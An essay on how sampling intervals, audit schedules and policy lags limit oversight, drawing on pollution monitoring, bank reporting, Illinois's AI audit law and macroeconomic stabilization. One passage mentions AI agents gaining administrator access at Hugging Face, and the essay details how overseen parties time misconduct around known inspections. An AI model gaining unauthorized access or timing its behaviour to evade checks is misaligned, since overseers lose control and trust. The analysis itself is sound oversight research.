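Engineers call a measurement taken at one moment a *sample*. Regular samples capture a fluctuation only if the interval between them is shorter than half the fluctuation's period, a rule known as the *Nyquist–Shannon condition*. More exactly, if a signal contains only frequencies below B, samples taken at a rate of 2B determine the whole signal, including its values between samples. Harry Nyquist published the underlying relation for telegraph signals in 1928, and Claude Shannon proved the theorem in 1949. The theorem is separate from Nyquist's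 stability criterion for feedback loops.

The sampling condition is only a minimum for an overseer. Reconstructing a signal at a given moment takes samples from before and after that moment, but someone who has to act now has only the earlier ones. Many faults also begin abruptly, and an abrupt change contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no sampling rate captures it exactly.

### A weekly fault on the calendar

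*Aliasing* occurs when someone samples a fast fluctuation too rarely, so that it looks slow or doesn't show up at all. Suppose an update every Monday corrupts some of the records an automated system uses, and the system repairs them over the following days. The system makes 70 errors on Monday, 60 on Tuesday, and so on down to 10 on Sunday. Three auditors each count that day's errors on Monday, January 4, 2027, and then return at different intervals to count again.

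| Visit | Every 7 days | Every 8 days | Every 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan 4: 70 | Jan 4: 70 | Jan 4: 70 |
| 2 | Jan 11: 70 | Jan 12: 60 | Jan 10: 10 |
| 3 | Jan 18: 70 | Jan 20: 50 | Jan 16: 20 |
| 4 | Jan 25: 70 | Jan 28: 40 | Jan 22: 30 |
| 5 | Feb 1: 70 | Feb 5: 30 | Jan 28: 40 |
| 6 | Feb 8: 70 | Feb 13: 20 | Feb 3: 50 |
| 7 | Feb 15: 70 | Feb 21: 10 | Feb 9: 60 |
| 8 | Feb 22: 70 | Mar 1: 70 | Feb 15: 70 |

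The system repeats the same pattern of errors every week, with an average of 40 a day. The weekly auditor reports a constant 70 errors a day, but would have reported a constant 10 if she had started on a Sunday. The auditor who comes every 8 days sees errors fall steadily for weeks and then jump, in a cycle of 56 days. The one who comes every 6 days sees errors drop suddenly and then rise steadily, in a cycle of 42 days.

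An auditor who visits every 8 days would see a weekly fault as a false 56-day cycle. The false cycle's frequency is the difference between the fault's frequency and the nearest multiple of the frequency of the visits, here 1/7 − 1/8 = 1/56 per day. She would have to visit more often than every 3.5 days to detect the weekly cycle, and daily to see the jump on Mondays.

An overseer who trusts the 8-day counts may credit her latest measure with the apparent improvement, relax it, and then tighten all her controls when the counts worsen again. Her corrections then follow a 56-day cycle that exists only in the counts. If the corrections are strong enough, they create a real 56-day cycle in the system.

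Most of this disappears if the auditor counts all the errors since her last visit instead of one day's. Averages over 8 days range only from 36 to 44 errors a day. Engineers do much the same when they filter out fast fluctuations before sampling. But the auditor can use this method only if somebody counted the errors on the days she was away.

### Breaches that fall between visits

If inspections take place every T days and a single breach lasts d days, with d shorter than T and the start of the breach unrelated to the schedule, the probability that an inspection falls within the breach is d/T. The sampling theorem is of little use here because a single breach has no period.

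OpenAI's agents needed 13 hours to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, and a yearly inspection would have had about a 1 in 670 chance of falling within that time. A yearly inspection would have had an 18 percent chance of falling within the whole 64-day episode, and a quarterly one a 70 percent chance. An inspector present at the time would still have had to understand what she saw.

If records preserve traces of a breach for another r days after it ends, the probability of an inspection in time rises to (d + r)/T, up to a maximum of 1. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, a yearly auditor has a 9 percent chance of arriving in time to find evidence of a two-day breach. If it keeps them for a year, the evidence will still be there whenever she comes. How long a company keeps its logs can therefore matter more than how often the auditor visits, though she still has to look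 in the right place.

### How old the findings are

Let D be the time an auditor takes to report. On the day a report comes out, its findings are already D old. They are still the latest findings until the next report, one interval T later, when they are T + D old. Averaged over the cycle, the age of the latest findings is

T/2 + D

If an annual audit's findings are published three months later, the latest available findings are between 3 and 15 months old, and 9 months old on average. A lasting fault that starts just after one audit can go unreported for 15 months. If the audit covers a whole year instead of a single date, the events it describes happened 3 to 15 months before publication.

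For fluctuations much slower than the audit interval T, periodic auditing acts like a constant delay of T/2 + D. The basic loop reduces only fluctuations with periods longer than about 6.5 times the delay, so a regulator who relies on such audits can dampen only swings that take roughly five years or more. This estimate excludes the time she needs to respond.

AI systems change considerably within these intervals. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimate that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows almost fivefold in 9 months and more than thirteenfold in 15. The current rate is uncertain, however, because METR, whose tests underlie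 both estimates, considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. The leading model also changes often. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, the median leader has held the top position for about seven weeks, so findings that are 9 months old may predate five or six changes of leader.

Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. A test showing that agents can't escape their sandbox may be worthless once the company has trained two newer models. A finding that on-call staff have no reliable way to escalate an alarm to someone who can stop a test run may still be true 15 months later, because companies reorganize more slowly than they train models.

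### The Illinois audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, will require some AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requirement goes further than similar laws in California and New York. The act covers developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

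Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, such a developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

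The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so its text alone doesn't determine D. If the first audit covers 2028 and the report comes out three months after the year ends, a deviation from January 2028 will be almost 15 months old by the time the public reads the report.

The audit mostly covers procedures, which change slowly, and the law sets shorter deadlines for reporting on things that change faster. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. If the summaries are quarterly and each describes an assessment made that week, the latest assessment the state has is on average about a month and a half old. But these summaries come from the company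 itself, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

Before the vote, industry objected more to the auditors' discretion than to the time between audits. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the trade group TechNet complained that private firms would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. Lawmakers kept the audit requirement but moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

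### When the subject knows the date

The probability d/T assumes that breaches and inspections are unrelated. A company that knows when the inspector is coming can behave better that day.

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides unusually clear evidence of what periodic audits miss. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, because collecting and analyzing the filters is expensive. In the agency's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement. Measuring every sixth day covers each day of the week once every 42 days, which keeps a weekly cycle from biasing the annual average. The EPA publishes the calendar for the whole year in advance, so anyone can look up the measurement dates.

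Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared particle levels on days when ground monitors were running and days when they were off, around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. He used readings from a NASA satellite that passes over each site every day. Levels were 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and it vanished when pollution had been far below that limit. The average therefore understates the gap when the measurements matter most. If ground-level pollution is proportional to the satellite reading, a 7 percent gap makes the official average about 6 percent too low.

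Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused the gap. Zou compared the same dates around sites with daily monitoring and found no gap. He also found none around more than 800 sites that measure other pollutants on the six-day schedule but where no legal limit applies. At 490 sites whose monitors were retired, the gap closed afterwards because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others, so polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days.

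Local governments, which face penalties when a county exceeds the limit, seem to have contributed to the gap. Cities issued 6,232 public warnings asking residents to drive less or save energy, and they were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That difference amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, so much of the gap must have other causes.

Some banks have reduced their borrowing just before reporting dates. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market* (Munyan, 2015) used confidential daily data to show that non-US banks removed an average of $170 billion from the repo market, where dealers borrow cash against securities, at the end of each quarter. This was about 10 percent of the market. Many of these banks reported their leverage as it stood on the last day of the quarter, whereas large US banks had to report averages over the quarter and so gained much less from a one-day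 reduction. The quarter-end figures were accurate for that day but understated the banks' leverage in the preceding weeks.

### Random dates

An inspector who chooses dates at random denies the inspected party the advantage of knowing them. Random timing also prevents aliasing. Shapiro and Silverman (1960), in *Alias-Free Sampling of Random Noise*, showed that samples at suitably random times can distinguish fluctuations that look the same in regular samples. An auditor who visited the system with the Monday fault at random times would get readings scattered between 10 and 70 errors a day, with no false trend. Even after 25 visits, though, her average would typically be off by about 4 errors a day.

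Random inspections leave overseers with older information than fixed yearly ones. If inspections average one a year and are equally likely on any day, the average time since the last one is a full year instead of six months, because long gaps take up more of the calendar than short ones. If each report takes three months, the average age of the latest findings rises from 9 months to 15, and there is no limit to how old they can get. Random inspections also catch somewhat fewer of the breaches that aren't timed to avoid the schedule. A six-month breach has a 39 percent chance of overlapping with a random inspection, compared with 50 percent under fixed yearly dates.

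*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) compares random and scheduled inspections in a model of a firm whose income depends on its reputation. The firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random times, but effort makes high quality more likely. Each costly inspection reveals the current quality to the public. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to keep making an effort, the cheapest policy is random inspection at a constant rate, so that the firm never has a period when it knows no inspection is coming. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little new.

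When an inspector wants both to learn about firms' quality and to motivate them to maintain it, the best policy exempts a recently inspected firm from inspection for a fixed period. When that period ends, she inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection. Firms still have a reason to maintain quality during the exemption, because quality persists and neglect now may still show at the next inspection. This reasoning applies less to anything a firm can fix the day before an inspection. Varas and colleagues compare such cases to material that students can cram, for which teachers use surprise quizzes.

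*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models an inspector who dismisses a worker she catches shirking. In this model, periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Most safety work is meant to delay breakdowns, so the result favors inspecting it at random.

Surprise audits are not always practical. The EPA chose its fixed calendar partly because random dates would have cost more to administer. In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, so it will know when the audit takes place. The auditor could still choose at random which weeks of records to examine, and tell the company only afterwards. If a company broke its rules in just one week of the year, an auditor who examined 10 weeks would have a 19 percent chance of including it, and the company could not know in advance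 which weeks would be examined.

### Triggers, logs and resident inspectors

Inspections can also respond to events instead of following a schedule. Suppose an error wanders at random, with a variance that grows by σ² per unit of time, and each correction returns it to zero. Correcting at a fixed interval T leaves an average squared error of σ²T/2. Correcting whenever the error reaches σ√T in either direction takes the same number of corrections on average and leaves σ²T/6, a third as much. Åström and Bernhardsson made this comparison in 1999. However, the second method requires measuring the error continuously.

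Under the Illinois law, each developer sets its own trigger for a new transparency report by describing in its framework how it decides that a model has been modified enough to require one. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so a research prototype used only internally, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, wouldn't trigger a report.

Continuous logs remove the gaps between samples, as long as the supervised party doesn't control when they run. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined a pollution monitor in Jersey City that someone may have shut down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013. They found that the monitor took 33 percent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas. An independent measurement, like Zou's satellite,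 can expose such gaps. Someone or something also has to read complete logs, which brings back the problem of volume.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can ask questions while events are under way, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have long done at nuclear power plants. Being on site brings T close to zero for whatever the evaluator can see, but D still depends on whom she may tell and how soon. If she reports outside the company only once a year, she shortens only the company's own feedback loop. She may also come to see things as the company's staff do, which is why the commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant.

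### Where a fixed schedule is better

Periodic reviews suit problems that develop slowly and that nobody can hide on the day of the review. Varas and colleagues give the example of US aircraft, which get one kind of check every 400 to 600 flight hours. Wear builds up with use, and the airline has its own reasons for wanting to find it. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the chain of command for emergencies or the rules on who can access a model's internal files. Scheduling the reviews lets specialists prepare and makes results comparable from year to year.

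Fixed inspection dates can also work well alongside self-reporting. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study an inspector who wants a firm to comply and to admit when it doesn't. In their model, she gets the most compliance by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the firm reports that it is out of compliance.

Illinois combines scheduled audits with a duty to report serious incidents, but fines alone give its largest developers little reason to be candid. Levi and colleagues report a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the audits cover, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The published audit summary may be a stronger incentive, if customers and investors read it.

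## Lagged economic policy that amplifies the cycle

Governments have tried to steady their economies for most of a century, so economic policy offers a much longer record of slow feedback than AI oversight does. *Countercyclical policy* counteracts the current phase of the economic cycle, for example by raising interest rates in a boom or cutting taxes in a slump. Because of lags, restraint meant for a boom may take effect in the slump that follows.

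### Friedman's condition

Milton Friedman worked out how accurate such a policy has to be in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, an essay he published in a 1953 collection. Let X be the deviation of national income from its trend as it would have been without the policy, and let Y be the amount by which the policy changes income. Let σx and σy be their standard deviations and r the correlation between them. Actual income then has the variance

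σx² + σy² + 2r·σx·σy

The policy stabilizes income only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

r < −σy / (2σx)

A policy can therefore push in the right direction more often than not and still make the economy less stable. If its effects are as large as the fluctuation it is meant to remove, it reduces the variance only when the correlation between the two is below −0.5. If both are normally distributed, a correlation of exactly −0.5 means that the policy pushes the right way two thirds of the time and leaves the variance unchanged. If it pushes the right way half the time, it doubles the variance.

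For a given negative r, the best size for the policy is |r|·σx, which leaves 1 − r² of the original variance. If r is −0.7, the government should aim to offset 70 percent of the fluctuation, which leaves about half of the variance.

In *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, Forder and Monnery (2019) consider this analysis Friedman's most important early contribution on stabilization policy. They suggest that economists later neglected it partly because Friedman himself preferred to argue from evidence about lags.

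### How late is too late

For a regular cycle, the correlation depends only on timing. Suppose income without policy follows a sine wave of period P, and the policy's effect is an inverted copy, g times as large, that arrives with a lag τ. Then r equals −cos(2πτ/P), and the policy multiplies the variance by

1 + g² − 2g·cos(2πτ/P)

For a full-size response, with g = 1, the variance ratio is 2 − 2cos(2πτ/P), so the policy reduces the variance only if the lag is shorter than P/6. At a lag of P/4 the policy doubles the variance, and at P/2 it quadruples it.

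A smaller response can lag longer and still help, because the policy reduces the cycle as long as g is below 2cos(2πτ/P). If the response is half the size of the cycle, the lag must be less than about 0.21·P. As the response approaches zero, this limit approaches P/4. The table applies the formula to a six-year cycle, roughly the average length of US business cycles since 1945.

| Lag | Full-size response | Half-size response | Best size | Variance left at best size |
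|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.07 | 0.28 | 97% | 0.07 |
| 6 months | 0.27 | 0.38 | 87% | 0.25 |
| 9 months | 0.59 | 0.54 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 15 months | 1.48 | 0.99 | 26% | 0.93 |
| 18 months | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 24 months | 3.00 | 1.75 | 0% | 1.00 |

The P/6 limit is close to the one for the shower, where even a strong correction reduces only fluctuations with periods longer than about 6.5 delays. However, Friedman's policy responds to what would have happened without it, whereas a bather responds to water she has already altered. His formula therefore leaves out the danger that a policy will react to its own earlier effects and produce growing swings. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, points out that economists call a policy "destabilizing" both when it raises the variance and when it makes a stable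 system unstable, although these are far from the same.

Recessions don't arrive on a schedule, however, and many disturbances fade instead of reversing. If a share q of a disturbance is expected to remain when the correction takes effect, the factor becomes 1 + g² − 2g·q. A full-size response then helps only if more than half of the disturbance remains. But a response of size q always helps a little, however long the lag, because it still opposes what is left.

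Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, made the main technical reply to Friedman using disturbances of this fading kind. In their model, output depends on its previous value, past policy and a random shock, and the policymaker responds to the level of output and its latest change. They found that weak feedback always reduces the variance of output. They also found that, despite the earlier points about delay, longer lags call for stronger policy. Their lags are gradual, so part of each measure works at once, and a policymaker who knows the lag exactly can compensate by acting more strongly at the start.

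Compensating for the lag can require large swings in policy. In one of Cooper and Fischer's parameter settings, half of any deviation carries over to the next period, and the direct effect of policy builds up by a fifth of the remaining distance each period. The best rule then responds four times as strongly to the change in output as to its level. It cuts the variance of output by a quarter, but the policy instrument has to swing more than six times as much as the shocks. Cooper and Fischer judge rules only by the variance of output, so these swings don't count against the rule. They agree with Friedman about *variable* lags, which make the latest change in output a poor guide, so policy should respond to it more gently.

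### Phillips's rules

A. W. Phillips, an engineer who became an economist, brought control theory into this debate. In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), he compared three ways for a government to correct a shortfall in production. *Proportional* policy responds to the present shortfall. *Integral* policy responds to the sum of past shortfalls, so the government keeps adding stimulus as long as production stays too low. *Derivative* policy responds to how fast production is changing. In *Stabilisation Policy and the Time-Forms of Lagged Responses* (1957), he used electronic simulators to test such rules under more complicated lags.

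A small model of the same type, with illustrative numbers, reproduces the problem he found. Demand falls permanently by one unit. Without policy, production would fall by four units, because people who lose income also spend less, and would approach that level with a time constant of one year. The proportional rule is meant to add half a unit of demand for each unit of lost production. The integral rule adds half a unit of demand per year for as long as one unit of production is missing. In the first two columns of results, measures take effect gradually, with an average lag of six months, while in the last column they take effect all at once after a fixed delay.

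| Rule | Shortfall that remains | Size of each cycle relative to the last | Longest fixed delay before swings grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 4 | – | – |
| Proportional | 1.3 | under 1% | 14.5 months |
| Integral | 0 | 58% | 6.5 months |
| Both together | 0 | 3% | 9.4 months |

The integral rule oscillates most, although it looks like common sense for a government to step up measures that have not yet solved the problem. By the time production is back on target, the government has built up a large stimulus and only then begins to withdraw it. In the example, the swings take more than five years each and shrink by less than half per cycle. Adding the proportional rule damps them, and a derivative rule can too.

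Phillips's work made the choice of rule a quantitative question that depends on the length and shape of lags. Few governments knew either.

### Acting less when the effect is uncertain

William Brainard, in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967), supplied a different reason for restraint, one that applies even without delay. Suppose a policymaker wants to close a gap G with a measure of size u. The measure changes the economy by b·u, but she knows only that b has an average of m and a standard deviation of s. Her expected squared error is

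(G − m·u)² + s²·u²

plus a term she can't influence. If she were certain of b, she would choose u = G/m. The size that minimizes the expected error is smaller:

u = (G/m) · 1 / (1 + s²/m²)

If the standard deviation of a measure's effect is half the average effect, the policymaker should do 80 percent of what she would do under certainty, and if it equals the average, she should do half. A larger measure makes the outcome more uncertain, so at some point the extra risk outweighs the extra correction. Uncertainty about the size of the coming shock doesn't change the answer, because she faces it whatever she does.

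Brainard's result assumes that the policymaker's uncertainty about b is unrelated to the shocks. The advice to respond gently can reverse if that assumption fails, or if the uncertainty is about something other than b. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that uncertainty about how persistent inflation is can justify a stronger response. If inflation feeds on itself, a gentle response may be too weak to work.

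### What the record shows

Comparing policy with what happened afterwards can mislead. In a model by Peston, the best possible policy has no correlation with the income it affects one period later, because it has removed all the predictable variation. Suppose that half of each deviation in income would carry over to the next period without policy. A government that offsets 20 percent of each deviation and one that offsets 80 percent both cut the variance by about 18 percent, but later income is negatively correlated with policy under the first and positively correlated under the second. Friedman's r avoids this problem only by using income as it would have been without policy, which nobody can observe. Every estimate of whether policy stabilized an economy therefore depends on a model of what would otherwise have happened.

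Measured lags are long enough to take Friedman's argument seriously. *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havranek and Rusnak, 2013) combined 67 published studies of how prices respond after a central bank raises its interest rate. Prices reached their lowest point after 29 months on average. The lag was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 months in formerly communist ones. It was longer where financial systems were more developed. In a six-year cycle, a full-size response with a 29-month lag would multiply the variance by 3.6. That figure is too pessimistic for monetary policy, because some of the effect comes well before prices reach their lowest point and output generally responds sooner than prices.

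Friedman's evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) reports that he and Schwartz studied 18 peacetime cycles since 1870 and found that the growth rate of money peaked 16 months before business activity did and reached its trough 12 months before. But the growth rate of any smooth cycle peaks a quarter of a period before its level does. In a four-year cycle, money growth would lead business activity by 12 months even if the amount of money and the level of business activity moved exactly together.

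Simulations of a fixed rule for money growth gave mixed results. According to Bordo and Schwartz, Friedman found that such a rule would have outperformed the Federal Reserve between the world wars, but in most studies of the period from 1945 to the mid-1960s, discretionary policy did better. In a study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, the rule did better. These comparisons all assume that firms and households would have reacted to the fixed rule much as they did to actual policy.

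The 1970s also show how a long recognition lag can make a reasonable-looking rule produce bad policy. In *The quest for prosperity without inflation* (2003), Athanasios Orphanides reconstructed the figures US policymakers had at the time. Productivity growth had slowed, but economists took years to understand this. Official estimates meanwhile showed the economy much further below its capacity than later estimates did, at times by well over five percentage points. If a central bank lowers its interest rate by half a point for each point of spare capacity, a five-point error makes the rate 2.5 points too low. Orphanides found that a standard rule, applied to the data of the time, would have produced much the same inflationary policy that the Federal Reserve followed. Political pressure also played a part, so misread data need not explain all of the inflation.

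Romer and Romer (1994) found a more favorable record in *What Ends Recessions?*, which examined US recoveries after the Second World War. The Federal Reserve usually cut interest rates quickly and sharply when a downturn began, and these cuts accounted for nearly all of the unusually fast growth early in recoveries. Congress rarely took special fiscal measures before a recession reached its low point, and the measures were usually small. Its delays therefore deprived the economy of help more than they caused swings. Romer and Romer also found several times when expansionary policy added substantially to growth that was already above normal.

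The most persistent amplification has little to do with lags. Frankel, Végh and Vuletin (2013), in *On Graduation from Fiscal Procyclicality*, found that over 90 percent of the developing countries in their sample tended to spend more in booms and less in slumps between 1960 and 1999. About a third of developing countries were countercyclical in the following decade, an improvement that Frankel and colleagues link to better institutions. A government that can borrow only in good times, or that faces pressure to spend whatever revenue comes in, amplifies the cycle even with perfect timing. Its r in Friedman's formula is positive, and faster statistics would not make it negative.

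The inflation after the pandemic gives evidence for both sides. In March 2021, eleven months after the US recession ended, Congress approved 1.9 trillion dollars of relief. Jordà, Liu and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* that fiscal support may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. That fits Friedman's account of a strong stimulus arriving during recovery. But unemployment was still above 6 percent when the law passed, so the size of the stimulus may have mattered more than its timing.

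Inflation passed 5 percent in mid-2021, but the Federal Reserve did not raise its interest rate until March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. By July 2023 it was close to 3 percent, the central bank had raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points, and unemployment was still below 4 percent. The late, forceful correction had not caused the slump many economists feared, but it probably explains only part of the fall in inflation. *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) attributed most of the initial surge to commodity prices and shortages, whose direct effects faded on their own. In autumn 2025, inflation was still around 3 percent, above the central bank's 2 percent target.

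### Ways around the lag

*Automatic stabilizers* are taxes and benefits that respond to the economy without a new decision. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and claim unemployment benefits, so the government supports their spending before anyone has declared a recession. This almost eliminates the recognition and decision lags. In 1948, Friedman proposed a framework that would have let the budget move automatically with income, and he wrote in its introduction that the proposal tended to offset cyclical fluctuations.

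Automatic stabilizers act early but offset only part of a shock. *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) estimates that they offset up to 20 percent of a shock to demand in the United States and up to 30 percent in the European Union. In the six-year cycle, a 20 percent response with a three-month lag reduces the variance by about a third, and a 30 percent response with the same lag reduces it by half, while a full-size response with a one-year lag does not reduce it at all. However, lawmakers have to set the strength of automatic stabilizers in advance, and a response designed for ordinary recessions may be wrong for a new kind of shock.

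A central bank can also set its interest rate according to a forecast, which compensates for the lag if the forecast is good. But people's beliefs about inflation help determine it, which makes this harder. *Backward-Looking Interest-Rate Rules, Interest-Rate Smoothing, and Macroeconomic Instability* notes that rules tied to inflation forecasts can cause fluctuations driven purely by self-fulfilling expectations. Many economists concluded that a central bank should respond to past inflation instead, but they had studied only small movements around the target. The paper's wider analysis gives examples in which backward-looking rules also allow lasting cycles.

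The water-bed effect also applies to economic policy. In *Design Limits and Dynamic Policy Analysis*, Brock, Durlauf and Rondina extend the analysis to economies where people form expectations rationally. A central bank may therefore report calmer long cycles while firms face more disruption from short ones.

Expectations can also make a policy take effect before it is enacted. Average rates on new 30-year US mortgages rose from about 3.1 percent at the end of December 2021 to about 3.9 percent in early March 2022, before the Federal Reserve's first rate increase. Lenders expected the increase, so part of the effect lag was negative for borrowers. This works only when people can predict the policy and believe it, and it also brings forward the effects of a mistaken policy.

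In its strongest form, the argument from expectations implies that a predictable policy neither steadies nor destabilizes output. Bordo and Schwartz describe a 1975 model by Sargent and Wallace in which people learn the central bank's rule and adjust their prices and wages to it. Only surprises then affect output, and people who know the rule can anticipate any systematic response. Long wage contracts and slow-moving prices weaken this conclusion, because people who can't adjust until next year are still affected by this year's policy.

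### A model of AI and lost wages

In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examines policy lags in the case of AI. He presents his model as a stress test under severe assumptions, not as a forecast. In the model, firms replace workers with AI, which reduces wages. Demand falls because workers spend 85 percent of their income, while owners of capital spend only 15 percent of theirs. Lower demand reduces profits, and firms automate further to cut costs. New kinds of work for people have the opposite effect.

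The government can replace lost wages with transfers, but these respond to conditions a lag ℓ earlier. Chen models the depth of the crisis as proportional to the fall in labor's share of income minus the transfers, or as zero if the transfers are larger. Suppose the share falls by three percentage points a year and the government replaces every lost point, but two years late. The gap is then six points while the fall continues. With a lag of six months, it is 1.5 points. If the fall accelerates, the gap widens.

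Chen assigns these lags to the main instruments:

| Instrument | Lag |
|---|---|
| Interest rates and other monetary policy | 0.1 to 0.5 years |
| Automatic stabilizers | 0 to 0.5 years |
| New transfers and tax changes | 1 to 3 years |
| Retraining and labor market reform | 3 to 10 years |

The fastest policy instruments are poorly suited to the problem. Cheaper credit doesn't restore lost wages, and existing unemployment insurance is designed for people who will soon find similar work.

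His simulations start with labor receiving 56 percent of income. If AI capability grows by 20 percent a year and the government does nothing, labor's share falls toward zero. If transfers worth 3 percent of output arrive more than two years late, the share falls by more than 40 percent. If transfers worth 10 percent arrive after six months, it stabilizes above 40 percent of income. The two transfer policies differ in size as well as lag, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of lag. In separate simulations that vary only the lag, the crisis deepens roughly linearly as the lag grows, and more steeply when transfers are small.

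The severe results depend heavily on the assumptions. When Chen drew all the parameters at random 2,000 times, new work absorbed the lost jobs in the median case, and about 14 percent of draws ended in a crisis-level shortfall in demand. With the values he lists, his formula puts the threshold for a self-reinforcing collapse at capability growth of about 44 percent a year or more, yet he describes his "extreme" scenario, which uses 40 percent, as past the threshold. In the equation he uses to derive the threshold, stronger feedback from demand makes the labor share more stable, which is the opposite of the spiral the model is meant to capture.

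Early wage data are inconclusive about whether such a spiral has begun. Across 22 groups of occupations, Chen finds that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in groups more exposed to AI. But much of that difference already existed between 2015 and 2019, before chatbots were widely used, and the additional slowdown is not statistically significant. He finds no clear relation between exposure and employment.

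This model's formula counts a shortfall in transfers but never an excess, so the model can't show what would happen if a large program arrived after new jobs had already restored demand. Friedman worried about this case, and a government with a lag of one to three years would need an estimate of its effects before choosing how much to spend.

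## The bullwhip effect in chains of delayed correction

Many corrections pass through a chain of stages, each reacting mainly to what its neighbor did. The *bullwhip effect* is the growth of fluctuations from one stage of such a chain to the next. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described it in supply chains in 1958.

Suppose a shop sells 100 cases of beer a week and waits four weeks for deliveries. The owner keeps enough beer in stock and on order to cover four weeks of sales. One week she sells 110 cases. She orders 110 to replace them and, if she expects the rise to last, another 40 to raise her total in stock and on order from 400 cases to 440. If her wholesaler also expects the rise to last and follows the same rule, he responds to her order for 150 by ordering 150 plus another 200. A 10 percent rise in the shop's sales has become a 250 percent rise in orders to his supplier. The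 next week the shop orders 110, and the wholesaler, who now has too much on the way, orders nothing.

Real supply chains show milder versions of this effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) report in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that Procter & Gamble's distributors ordered diapers more erratically than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers varied more than customer demand did, and orders for the company's chips varied even more.

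### Four causes, and what delay adds

Delay alone doesn't produce the effect. Lee and colleagues start from a buyer who does not use past sales to forecast, whose supplier can always deliver after a fixed time, who pays no fixed cost per order and who faces a constant price. Her best policy is to order exactly what she sold in the last period, so her orders vary as much as her sales do, however long delivery takes. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives four causes of amplification:

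| Cause | What buyers do | Role of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Treat a rise in sales as a sign of more to come | Amplifies even without delay, and more with a longer one |
| Order batching | Save up several periods' needs for one order | None needed, though batching itself makes information late |
| Price changes | Stock up when the price is low | None needed |
| Shortage gaming | Order more than they need when the supplier rations goods in proportion to orders | None needed, though slow supply can prolong a shortage |

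Lee and colleagues list long lead times as a contributing factor for only one cause of the bullwhip effect, forecasting. In their model, demand in each period has a correlation ρ with demand in the previous period. If ρ is 0.5, the variance of orders in the model is 1.75 times that of sales when goods arrive immediately, and 2.9 times when delivery takes four periods.

Batching can make orders vary even when demand is steady. A shop that sells exactly ten cases a day and orders every fifth day sends its supplier one order for 50 and then nothing for four days. If many shops order on the same day, their orders combine into a larger spike. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers that receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week.

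### The minimum amplification per stage

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how much amplification forecasting and lead time produce together. Suppose a stage keeps L weeks of expected sales in stock and on order, and expects sales to equal their average over the last p weeks. When a new week enters the average and an old one drops out, the forecast changes by the difference between the two divided by p. If D(t) is demand in week t, the stage therefore orders

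q(t) = D(t) + (L/p)·(D(t) − D(t−p))

If demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand, which equals

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

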